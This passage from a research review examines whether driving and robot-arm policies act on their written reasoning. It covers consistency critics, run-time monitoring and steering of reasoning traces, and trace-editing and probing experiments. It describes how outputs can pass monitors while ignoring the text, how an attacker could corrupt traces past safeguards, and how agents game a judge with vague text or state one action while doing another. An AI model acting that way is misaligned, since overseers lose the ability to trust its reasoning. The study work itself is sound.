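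The checks are also lenient towards vague text. A justification that makes no specific claim about the car's motion automatically passes the fifth check. Wang and colleagues' agents learned to write generic descriptions when a judge rewarded accuracy, and a driving policy could learn to do the same.

### Training a planner to be consistent

Gemini then labelled 40,000 outputs, half of which contained a planted mistake. Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict these labels. On 250 new examples, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87%. Pinocchio did worst on the second check (78%) and best on the third (94%).

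Pinocchio served as a critic during reinforcement learning. Each output earned

reward = −(path error) + Σ log P(check passes) + format reward

where the sum covers the five checks and P is the critic's probability. Because of the logarithm, one broken link outweighs several good ones. If every check has a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.01, the sum is about −5.

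The researchers compared this reward with several others, starting each time from the same supervised planner and using about 100,000 scenes, mostly from recordings in the United States. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with pass rates in percent:

| Training | Path error (m) | All five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
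| Path error | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Similarity to the expert's reasoning | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Text that makes the planner's own path more probable | 5.546 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Path more probable with its own text than with text for another manoeuvre | 4.196 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Consistency critic | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

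Training with a reward based only on path error, which ignores the text, raised the overall pass rate by almost 16 points. Most of the gain was in the two checks that involve the path. This is probably because the planner had already learned to describe what an expert driver would do, so as its path moved closer to the expert's, the path also moved closer to the description. That could happen even if neither the path nor the description influenced the other.

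The critic raised the pass rate by another 18 points, but path error was 3.7% higher than with training on path error alone (Foutter and colleagues put the increase at about 5%). On scenes from the United States, the pass rate rose from 47.4% to 64.8% and path error was 3.0% higher.

The critic has a much smaller lead over the reward for similarity to the expert's reasoning, which used an off-the-shelf model as its judge. With that reward, 57.5% of outputs passed all checks, and the path error was slightly lower than with the critic. The critic did better on whether the path fits the manoeuvre and the justification, which are the checks most relevant here, but worse on describing the scene.

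Using Gemini to judge the finished planners also favours the critic, because Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels. Part of the four-point lead may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Human judges would have made the final comparison more convincing.

The two rewards based on probabilities were meant to tie the path more closely to the text, but one made consistency worse and the other did no better than training on path error. Foutter and colleagues didn't edit the trained planners' text, so we don't know whether either reward made the path depend more on the text.

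### Five scenes against three

Foutter and colleagues expected consistency to matter most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint one hazard into each camera image, such as a fire, a car on the wrong side of the road or a fallen cyclist. Each planner produced one scored output per edited scene. Gemini compared it with the output for the original scene and gave marks of 0, 1 or 2 for the reasoning, for the path, and for whether both responded to the hazard consistently. Only a 2 counted as a success:

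| Planner | Reasoning (%) | Path (%) | Both, consistently (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency critic | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Similarity to the expert's reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Path error | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that training for faithfulness made the planner 1.6 times as responsive as a leading policy. This is the ratio of 7.6% (five successes in 66 scenes) to 4.6% for Alpamayo (three successes in 65 scored scenes, a total that fits its percentages). If the two planners were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about seven times in ten, so the result is not evidence of an improvement.

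The path scores are better evidence. The planner trained with the critic reacted clearly in 21 scenes, compared with 10 for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference less likely to be due to chance. But the planner trained on path error reacted in 16, so the critic may have contributed little. The test may also have been harder for Alpamayo because it normally combines several cameras, and the hazard appeared only in the forward view.

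The critic-trained planner's path earned full marks in 21 scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the path responded properly to a hazard that the text had missed, described vaguely or put in the wrong place, so the text may not have guided the driving in those scenes.

In a scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained on path error wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The critic-trained planner wrote that it would slow down, then slowed down.

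### Passing every check while ignoring the text

Foutter and colleagues offer a proof that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. It assumes the strict policy described in the first section, where each stage depends only on the one before it. Anything in the justification must then come from the scene description, anything in the manoeuvre from the justification, and anything in the path from the justification through the manoeuvre. A perfect judge would therefore pass every link in every output, so a policy that fails some checks can't be faithful in this sense.

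The proof assumes that if one stage came from another, the two must agree. The car that mistook a fallen tree for a shadow, and drove on for that reason, had a faithful trace, but Gemini would fail it on the first check because the image shows a tree. Similarly, if a planner always turned left after writing "turn right", its path would depend entirely on the text but contradict it. The proof holds if consistency means only that each stage can be traced to the previous one, but the five checks test whether the stages make sense together. A failed check can therefore result from poor perception or poor control as well as unfaithful reasoning.

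Consistency is also not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a car has two separate networks. The planning network turns camera images into a path and never receives text. The writing network uses the same images to produce the description, the justification and the manoeuvre. At the fallen tree, the planning network steers into the left lane. The writing network outputs a description of a tree blocking the road and a free left lane, a justification for going around, and the manoeuvre "lane change left".

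This output passes all five checks, and every other output will too if both networks are good enough. But if someone overwrites "lane change left" with "lane keeping", the car still changes lanes, because the steering doesn't depend on the text.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result in existing driving VLAs. It inserted text calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model could use the camera images or the record of its recent motion. The paper concludes that current driving models produce their reasoning in parallel with the path. That conclusion is too general, because Alpamayo 1.5's path responded to the meaning of inserted text in tests by Nguyen and colleagues and by Manalu and colleagues.

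### Choosing the action that fits the plan

Rewards encourage agreement between the plan and the action but don't guarantee it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that guarantees in driving come mainly from rule-based programs outside the policy. A less strict option is to leave the policy unchanged and check its proposed actions before the robot carries them out.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simulated robot arm's actions matched its written plans. The researchers trained the π0 policy to write a plan, a list of finished steps, and the next step, using OneTwoVLA's method of switching between text and movement. On familiar tasks, a version trained on ten tasks always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the arm picked up the cream cheese after the policy had written that it needed the soup.

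Their method, called SEAL, has three stages:

1. The policy proposes ten different movement sequences for the step it has just written.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play them out.
3. GPT-4o looks at images from before and after each sequence and judges whether the step is complete. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on the largest of the researchers' three datasets:

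| Test | π0, no text | Text, no checking | Text with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16 | 38 | 53 |

Each figure comes from at least 500 episodes, so the gains from checking are well beyond what chance would explain. The gains also show that the policy could often produce a suitable movement but didn't reliably pick it.

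Checking can't help if none of the proposed actions would work. If each proposal has a 20% chance of completing the step, at least one of ten will complete it 89% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, at least one will complete it only about 10% of the time. With checking, success at putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket rose from 30% to 82%, but success with the milk and the tomato sauce rose only from 2% to 4%.

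The experiment's main weakness is that its predictions came from copies of the same simulator in which the robot was tested, so a movement that worked in the preview was certain to work again. In effect, the robot had ten attempts at every step and kept a successful one. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and either would sometimes be wrong. Checking also increased the average time per step from 147 milliseconds with one proposal to 347 with ten, and each answer from GPT-4o took seven to ten seconds in the background.

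Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between plan and outcome a lack of faithfulness, but Foutter and colleagues use the word differently. In SEAL, the text does influence the action. If the plan named the butter instead of the soup, GPT-4o would approve different movements. But the text doesn't explain why the policy proposed those ten movements, and if the plan is wrong, SEAL will select a movement that carries out the wrong plan.

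### Training on predicted consequences

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, move the checking into training, so the robot needs only one proposal when it runs. Their policy, CoRAct, writes its reasoning trace in numbers rather than sentences. The trace gives the intended change in the gripper's position and angle, whether the gripper should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image.

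One part of the model writes this trace, another produces a chunk of eight movements, and a third predicts the next camera image from the movements. The image predictor has no access to the trace. If it did, it could draw the gripper at the position given in the trace, and its prediction would always agree with the trace.

The policy produces movements by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. Different starting numbers lead to different movements. After ordinary training, the researchers freeze the whole model and train only a small component that chooses the starting numbers. For each situation it tries eight, and each resulting movement earns

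R = −Σ λ_k e_k + λ_v exp(−d / τ)

The errors e_k measure how far the movement departs from the trace in position, angle and gripper state. d is the distance between the target point in the trace and the gripper's location in the predicted image. The λs are weights, and τ sets how quickly the second term shrinks as d grows. Training favours starting numbers that score above the average of their group.

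Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured success on two simulated benchmarks, in percent:

| Version | VLABench | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 39.2 | 68.6 |
| Intended movement in the trace | 44.3 | 72.9 |
| Target point added to the trace | 47.5 | 73.5 |
| Reward for following the movement | 49.3 | 74.6 |
| Reward for reaching the target point as well | 51.8 | 75.5 |

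The rewards made the actions match the stated plan much more closely. The average difference between the stated and actual change in position fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres, the distance from the target point fell from 6.0 to 0.5 pixels, and gripper agreement rose from 69.8% to 91.8%. Success rose much less, by 4.3 points on VLABench and 2.0 on RoboCasa. Each figure comes from about 500 episodes, so either gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in success over the policy without a trace came from writing the trace, not from the rewards.

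It is also unclear whether the rewards taught the policy to follow its text. During this training, the traces came from human demonstrations, and their movement fields were calculated from the demonstrators' recorded motions, so a movement that matched the trace also matched what the human did. The rewards may therefore have partly served as extra imitation training. Training a policy with the same rewards but without a trace would help separate the two effects.

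On a real robot, CoRAct succeeded in 50 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 37 for the next best policy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version without the rewards in these trials. To save time, separate components predicted the numbers and fixed rules assembled them into the trace, so the robot didn't write it piece by piece.

Tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the trace after mistakes give a better indication that the movements follow it. On a flower-arranging task, corrections raised success from 24% to 52% for the version without the rewards and from 26% to 66% for the version with them. On a task with chemistry tubes, the increases were from 22% to 40% and from 30% to 52%. The gains were somewhat larger with the rewards, but two tasks are too few to establish that difference.

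## Correcting the reasoning while the agent runs

If an agent's actions depend on its written reasoning, a person or a second model can improve the actions by correcting that reasoning, without further training. Researchers have tried this since the first ReAct agents in 2022. When GPT-5.6 Sol corrected CoRAct's reasoning traces after mistakes, success on the two tasks rose by 18 to 40 points.

### Repairs by hand

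In an ALFWorld game about retrieving a keychain, the agent built by Yao and colleagues made a false statement in one of its thoughts and then failed. A person replaced the false sentence with a hint and edited one later thought. The agent wrote the remaining thoughts and commands itself, and this time it completed the task. Yao and colleagues conclude that tasks become much easier when a person only has to edit a few thoughts. Their evidence is a single episode, so it shows that such edits can work but not how often they do.

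Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on a real robot arm. A person gives the robot a hint in ordinary language, and a model such as ChatGPT rewrites it as an Embodied Chain-of-Thought trace. The policy then chooses its movements with the corrected trace held fixed in its input. On the hardest tasks, one correction per attempt raised success from 32% to 80%, according to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. Those percentages require at least 25 attempts each (8 and 20 successes), and even with so few, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

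The size of the gain suggests that the policy could often produce the right movements on these tasks but had written the wrong reasoning. The gain also partly reflects the person's knowledge, since someone who can see the table knows which object is the right one. With its reasoning corrected, the policy beat OpenVLA and RT-2-X even when they received modified instructions. This is some evidence that a hint works better in the reasoning than in the instruction, although a better test would compare the two placements using the same hint and the same policy.

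The same access that lets someone correct a reasoning trace also lets an attacker corrupt it. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to confirm a command, don't check the trace. An attacker would need access to the software that runs after the agent writes its reasoning and before the robot moves, but wouldn't have to touch the robot or alter its camera images.

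A person correcting the reasoning by hand also has to read it in time. DeepThinkVLA writes a new reasoning trace for every ten time steps of movement, which is too often for a person to check every trace.

### Scoring an unfinished trace

Karnik and colleagues automated the correction and tested it on two policies, Alpamayo 1.5 for driving and DeepThinkVLA for a simulated robot arm. For each policy, they ask whether a monitor can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the policy is still writing (correctability). They also ask whether the improved reasoning changes the behaviour meaningfully and in the intended direction (actionability).

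Their method, TRUST, uses a separate vision-language model to estimate whether a half-written trace will be correct. To train it, the researchers had each policy write six traces for the same scene and kept the scenes where the traces contradicted one another. Claude Opus 5 then labelled each trace using the images. A driving trace counts as correct only if its claims about the scene are true and the action it proposes is appropriate. For example, "Keep speed, the light is green" is wrong behind a braking car, even if the light is green. The researchers left out traces that Claude couldn't classify, and trained the model on about 49,000 driving traces and 47,000 robot traces.

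During training, every position in a trace carries the label of the finished trace. The value model therefore learns to estimate, from the observation and the words so far,

V = P(finished trace is correct | observation, words so far)

If V falls below a threshold, TRUST steers the next token. It takes the ten tokens that the policy considers most probable, adds each one to the text in turn and scores the result. The new probability of a token w is proportional to

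p(w) × exp(β × [g(w) − ḡ])

Here p(w) is the policy's own probability for token w. The score g(w) = log[V / (1 − V)] is the log-odds of a correct trace if the policy writes w next, and ḡ is the average score of the ten candidates. The strength β is 15 for driving and 10 for the robot arm.

This adjustment can change token probabilities substantially. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, and the value model estimates a 50% chance of a correct trace after the first and 55% after the second. With β = 15, the second token's probability rises to more than 80%. The adjustment stops once V is back above the threshold.

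The monitor needs only the images and the text, so it could check a policy whose internal workings are secret. Steering also needs the policy's probabilities for the next token. It increases Alpamayo's computing time by about 81%, to 2.3 seconds per decision. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 32 metres in that time. DeepThinkVLA, running on a different graphics card, takes 4.4 seconds per decision.

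### Better reasoning and fewer collisions in driving

Karnik and colleagues compared steering with a simpler use of the same value model, in which the policy writes four complete traces and acts on the highest-scoring one. The two methods take about the same time. They judged the text on 730 new traces and the driving on 888 clips in AlpaSim, a driving simulator. They also reported results for 300 hard clips, in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path.

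| | No correction | Best of four | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces (%) | 75.9 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| Wrong traces made correct (%) | – | 46.0 | 76.1 |
| Correct traces made wrong (%) | – | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Collisions, hard clips (%) | 15.3 | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| Collisions, all clips (%) | 16.2 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| Greatest distance from the recorded path, hard clips (m) | 67.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 |

Steering can correct a driving policy's reasoning by leading it to a trace it would rarely have written otherwise. Picking the best of four traces can't help if all four are wrong. In one scene, all six unsteered traces were wrong and all six steered traces were correct. One unsteered trace recommended moving left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist, while one steered trace recommended stopping for the stop sign ahead.

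The monitor caught 86.4% of the wrong traces but also flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. Because most traces were correct, about 27% of its alarms were false. These false alarms explain how steering could spoil some good reasoning.

Claude Opus 5 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so part of the improvement could come from learning its preferences. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 100 scenes instead, the share of correct traces still rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, a slightly smaller gain than under Claude Opus 5.

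The collision result needs more caution. On the hard clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32, a drop that Karnik and colleagues report as statistically significant. Over all 888 clips they fell only from 144 to 136, so on the other 588 clips they rose from 98 to 104. The way the researchers chose the hard clips probably exaggerates this contrast. Some of the unsteered car's worst runs were probably bad luck, so a second run of the same clips would tend to go better even without correction. For the same reason, steering would look slightly worse than it is on the remaining clips.

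The best-of-four policy is a partial check because it also drove the hard clips again. It stayed closer to the recorded path but had as many collisions as the unsteered car, so a fresh run doesn't automatically avoid collisions. A second unsteered run would have been a better control. The fairest measure of the car's overall safety is the drop of about one percentage point across all the clips, which is small enough to be due to chance.

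### Did the car follow its corrected text?

In one example, Alpamayo was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. Karnik and colleagues replaced this with text about stopping for the arrow. Alpamayo then planned to slow towards a stop, and the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres, counting only the best of six samples each time.

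To look for the same effect across the hard clips, the researchers searched the traces for words such as "stop", "yield" and "slow down" and measured the car's speed over the following second. Steering raised the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066. The total change in speed after these statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second.

If those totals are sums over thousands of statements, the slowdown would be negligible, at less than a hundredth of a metre per second per statement. If they are averages per clip, each statement came with a slowdown of about 0.9 metres per second before steering and 1.2 after. Either way, the slowdown per statement grew by only about a quarter, and most of the increase in the totals came from the larger number of statements.

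It is still unclear why steering helped. On average, the unsteered car drove 2.57 metres per second faster than the human driver, and the steered car drove 2.27 faster. A car that generally drives too fast may benefit from more statements about braking, whether or not each one is correct. Karnik and colleagues also warn that strong steering can produce text unlike the traces the value model learned from, and that the model's scores are less reliable for such text. Adding the same number of braking statements at random moments would show how much of the benefit depends on correct reasoning.

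Still, steering changes only the text, so if the driving changes by more than it ordinarily varies between runs, the text must be the cause. This fits the earlier intervention tests, in which Alpamayo 1.5's path changed according to the meaning of inserted sentences.

### Better reasoning without better results on the robot arm

DeepThinkVLA's traces were wrong more often than Alpamayo's, with an error rate of 42.8%. The judge scored four kinds of claim separately, on 996 traces for each. Because every decision takes longer with steering, the comparison here is with the best of 32 complete traces. The table gives the percentage of correct claims:

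| Claim | No correction | Best of 32 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper holds the object | 69.3 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| What to do next | 68.8 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Where things are | 82.2 | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| Which object is which | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |

In one scene, the policy wrote that it was holding a moka pot and should put it on the stove, although its gripper was empty. The steered trace described the gripper as above the pot and gave grasping the pot as the next step.

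Yet steering hardly changed the success rate, which was 78.9% without it and 78.3% with it in 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus. The policy failed in about a fifth of the episodes, so it had plenty of room to improve. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the new text did affect the movements, but it hurt about as often as it helped.

The table suggests one reason. In the name-swapping experiment, DeepThinkVLA's success depended heavily on the object names in its trace, at least on some tasks. Steering didn't improve those names, which were already correct 94% of the time. It corrected claims about the grasp and the next action, and the policy may not use those claims much.

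### Stated intentions and the gripper

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper did what the trace announced. They searched the traces for words about grasping and releasing, which appeared in 81% of them, and compared the width between the robot's fingers before the trace with the width during the next ten time steps. Movements of up to 2 millimetres counted as no movement. The table gives the share of stated intentions in percent:

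| Finger movement | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9 | 10.4 |
| No detectable movement | 76.1 | about 76 |

Much of the 76% may have harmless explanations. If the gripper has already closed around a bowl, a trace about grasping the bowl calls for no further movement. A trace such as "Pick up the cream cheese and move it above the bowl" can also appear several action chunks before the gripper reaches the cream cheese.

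A robot that needs 150 time steps to pick up one object and put it down would go through 15 chunks, and about 12 of the traces would mention grasping or releasing. Even if the gripper followed every trace, it would close only once and open only once, so at least ten of those 12 traces, or 83%, would come with no gripper movement. By this rough calculation, the observed 76% is not evidence that the robot's actions depart from its reasoning. A better measure would leave out cases where the gripper is already in the stated position and count movements over the next few chunks.

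Movements opposite to the trace are harder to explain as harmless. When a trace announced a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. A brief wobble wouldn't count as closing, because even the gripper's widest opening in the chunk had to be narrower than before. Some of these closures may still be consistent with the trace, which can mention the release at the end of a plan while the robot is still closing its fingers for the grasp. If the search also counted "open the drawer" as an intention to open the gripper, a robot that correctly closed its fingers around the handle would appear to contradict its text.

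Steering made the text and the gripper's movements agree more often, but the share of intentions followed by any movement barely changed (23.9% and 24.4%). The gripper may have begun to follow its text slightly more, but it is at least as likely that the corrected text more accurately described what the gripper was going to do anyway.

### Replacing the whole trace

For a more direct test, Karnik and colleagues replaced the policy's traces in 100 LIBERO-Plus episodes and let the robot carry out the resulting movements. Some replacements reversed one kind of claim, such as changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", and left the rest of the trace alone. The last column gives the share of edited chunks in which the gripper command differed from the original run:

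| Text given to the policy | Success (%) | Difference from the original (95% interval) | Different gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original trace | 86 | – | – |
| A correct trace | 89 | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1 |
| Grasp claims reversed | 87 | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7 |
| Object names changed | 87 | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8 |
| Claims about position reversed | 88 | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2 |
| Next action reversed | 91 | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8 |
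| Gibberish | 90 | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2 |
| No text | 91 | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6 |

The policy succeeded no more often with a correct trace than with gibberish or an empty space. When the next action was reversed, so that "grasp" became "release", the policy succeeded slightly more often than before, though a robot that carried out its text should have failed. None of the edits detectably changed how close the gripper came to the target object, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimetres.

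Every replacement scored higher than the original traces, but this doesn't show that the traces do harm, because all seven comparisons use the same 100 original episodes. If the policy happened to do slightly worse than usual in those, every replacement would look better. Yin and colleagues found the opposite on the standard LIBERO tasks, where blanking out the text lowered the same policy's score by about four points.

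The gripper commands did change in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks. Timing may explain part of this, because a small early difference can shift when the fingers close for the rest of the episode. The size of the change depended little on how relevant the edit was to the movement, and an edit that reversed the next action altered fewer commands than gibberish did.

### Two experiments on one policy

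The result seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues, who lowered DeepThinkVLA's success rate from 97.3% to 76.5% by swapping object names in its reasoning traces. When Karnik and colleagues changed object names, the success rate went from 86% to 87%.

In the name-swapping study, restoring a correct trace raised success by 48 points when the instruction was wrong. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Karnik and colleagues, who always left the instruction correct. A correct trace may help a policy a lot when the instruction is wrong but add little when it only repeats a correct instruction. The studies' results conflict only for cases where the instruction is right and the trace is wrong.

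Differences in the tasks explain much of that disagreement. Trinh and colleagues measured their 21-point loss on LIBERO-Goal, where only the text identifies the task, but the loss was 3 to 6 points on the other three suites. Karnik and colleagues' full set of 1,509 episodes is split almost equally among altered versions of the four suites. If the 100 episodes in the replacement test had the same mix, Trinh and colleagues' figures would imply an average loss of about 8.5 points.

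That is still outside the interval of −5 to 7 in the table, so the mix of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the difference. But only about 26 of the 100 episodes would come from the Goal suite, and the swap affected that suite's tasks very unevenly. It cut success at turning on the stove from 100% to 60% but didn't lower success at putting the bowl on top of the cabinet. Such a small sample could easily include few of the vulnerable tasks. Trinh and colleagues ran 600 episodes per condition on the Goal suite alone, but the suite has only ten tasks, so their result also depends on which tasks it contains.

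The two experiments also edited the reasoning differently. Trinh and colleagues replaced every mention of an object, and the false name seemed to do the most harm when it matched something in the scene. An edit that changes only one claim about an object might leave its correct name elsewhere in the trace, and a false name that matches nothing on the table might do no harm. The experiments may therefore have differed in how often their edits gave the robot a wrong object to reach for.

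The doubled markers around Trinh and colleagues' inserted traces could also explain part of the 21-point loss. If the markers alone caused a loss of several points over a whole episode, the swapped names caused less of the loss than it seems.

Trinh and colleagues found that random tokens did less harm than swapped names, and Karnik and colleagues found no harm from gibberish, so DeepThinkVLA can evidently complete many tasks without meaningful text. A plausible false name could still make it act wrongly, just as a false decision changed Alpamayo 1.5's path far more than deleting its text did.

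### A test that would decide

The simplest way to settle the matter is to run both kinds of edit on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with the same version of the policy, the same starting positions and a correct instruction:

| Text inserted | What a large drop in success would mean |
|---|---|
| The policy's own trace, unchanged | The insertion procedure does harm |
| No text | These tasks require some text, even with a correct instruction |
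| A trace naming an object that isn't in the scene | Losing the correct name is enough to do harm |
| A trace naming another object in the scene | If the row above shows no drop, the false name draws the arm to the wrong object |
| Karnik and colleagues' edit of object names | They missed the effect because of their tasks or sample size |

The researchers should also score whether the robot completes the task named in the altered text. A robot that reaches for the wrong object and one that merely fumbles both fail the original task, so scoring that task alone can't tell them apart. Trinh and colleagues suggest this measure themselves, along with reinserting unchanged traces over whole episodes and combining a wrong instruction with an empty trace.

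All of this would take little computing time. Running 600 episodes would take less than ten hours on one graphics card, at the 57 seconds per episode that Trinh and colleagues recorded for unedited runs.

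## What the written reasoning leaves out

DeepThinkVLA completed most of its tasks even with gibberish in place of its reasoning trace, which means that much of what determined its movements can't have come from that text. Some researchers have looked for other sources of a model's decisions by studying what happens inside it while it writes.

### A key, a door and four moves

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text characters. The agent has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the language model gpt-oss-20b receives the whole grid and is told whether it has the key, but it gets no record of its earlier moves. It writes its reasoning, typically about 1,500 tokens, and then chooses left, right, up or down. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is.

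The grid is small enough for a program to calculate the best moves from every position. It involves no camera images or motor control, so the results apply more to text-game agents than to robot arms.

To find out which move the model prefers partway through a trace, the researchers cut the trace short, add a fixed phrase that demands an answer, and read off the probabilities of the four moves. This is the cutting test of Lanham and colleagues, repeated at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart. If â_k is the most probable move at point k, the decision settles at

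k* = min { k : â_j = â_k for all j ≥ k }

If the preferred moves at six successive points are up, right, up, right, right and right, the decision settles at the fourth point.

### The preferred move settles halfway through

Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move changed six times on average and settled at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. The probability of the move it eventually made rose mostly gradually, from an average of 35% in the first tenth of the trace to 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move settled at a median of 32% of the way through the shortest quarter of traces and 60% of the way through the longest quarter.

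Okcu and colleagues could identify a concluding sentence that named the final move in 753 decisions. In all but one of them, the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. The definition exaggerates the delay somewhat, because a sentence counts as concluding only if no later sentence mentions a different move, which tends to pick out sentences near the end.

The model brings up possible moves much earlier, at a median of 30% of the way through the trace. It settled only 37% of its decisions before mentioning any candidate move. In the other 63%, it had already written about at least one option, which could have helped it choose. Someone reading the trace as it appears will therefore often see the options before the model settles on one, but won't see its conclusion until later.

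### Whether the second half of the trace matters

The timing doesn't show that half of the reasoning is useless. Researchers can identify the settling point only in hindsight, because it is defined as the last change in the preferred move. The text after it might be a check that happened to find no mistake. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, the preference still changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

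What the model writes changes around the settling point. The share of sentences describing the grid falls from 68% before it to 29% afterwards, while the share working out a solution rises from 25% to 45%. Both shifts are larger than ordinary progress through a trace would explain, though gpt-oss-20b labelled the sentences itself and the labels are only roughly accurate. Much of the text that looks like working out a route therefore appears when the model already favours its final move.

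To test whether text can still change a decision at different stages, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the correct move was the model's second choice, then forced an answer:

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Share of cases that switched to the inserted move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5 |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0 |
| 95% or more | 62.5 |

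A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. Late text that contradicts a preference can evidently overturn it, even when the preference is strong. However, unlike Macar and colleagues' models, this model had no chance to reject the inserted sentence because it had to answer immediately. The sentence also names a move just before the model has to name one, so copying that move would produce the same result.

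*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment on gpt-oss-20b, which altered the text instead of adding to it. The researchers located the sentence after which the model's confidence in its answer rises most, then changed numbers before or after that point in its reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before that point and in 95% if they came after. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

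When Scalena and colleagues heavily damaged the later text but left the earlier reasoning intact, the answer changed in 28% of runs. This result doesn't fully support their description of the later text as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the decision without influencing it. It seems safer to say that the early text often contributes to the decision, and that much of the later text comes after the decision but can still change it.

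### Reasoning borrowed from another decision

Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the grid from one decision and the beginning of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. They tested 396 such pairs, cutting off the borrowed trace at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. On average, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the borrowed trace, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid.

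With the longest borrowed traces, the model's first choice matched the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of cases. The figure was 98.5% when the grid and the trace led to the same move. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

Most early sentences describe the grid, so the borrowed text probably gave the agent a false position. The model often relied on that description even though the correct grid was in the prompt throughout. Lin and colleagues' driving model similarly relied on planted text when choosing navigation commands.

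The shortest borrowed traces had an oddly strong effect, though. The first tenth of a trace gave the eventual move an average probability of only 35% in the timing experiment, but the first tenth of a borrowed trace gave it about 60% or more. Perhaps the pairs came from decisions where the agent settled on a move unusually early.

### What the model represents

The written reasoning is only one source of evidence about a decision. Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes its input, by training a small classifier called a probe on them. If the probe can predict a fact from the activations, they contain information about that fact.

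Okcu and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes used activations either from the last three tokens before the reasoning or from its last three tokens. Their accuracy, in percent, on situations they had not seen in training was:

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent holds the key | 100 | 89.5 |
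| Whether the door is open | 100 | 88.6 |
| The agent's exact cell | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| The agent's cell, to within one step | 95.5 | 60.8 |

Guessing the exact cell would succeed 2.6% of the time, so the probes found real information. The perfect score for the key is unsurprising, because the prompt includes whether the agent has it. After reasoning, the model was about to produce a move and could still refer back to the grid in its input, so the lower scores at that point don't mean that it had lost information about the grid.

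In separate runs, the researchers also asked the model direct questions about its surroundings. For three decisions where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the chosen direction was blocked. These examples come from a small set selected mainly for failures, and the model may have located the wall only because it was asked. They show that correct information can be available to the model without determining the agent's action.

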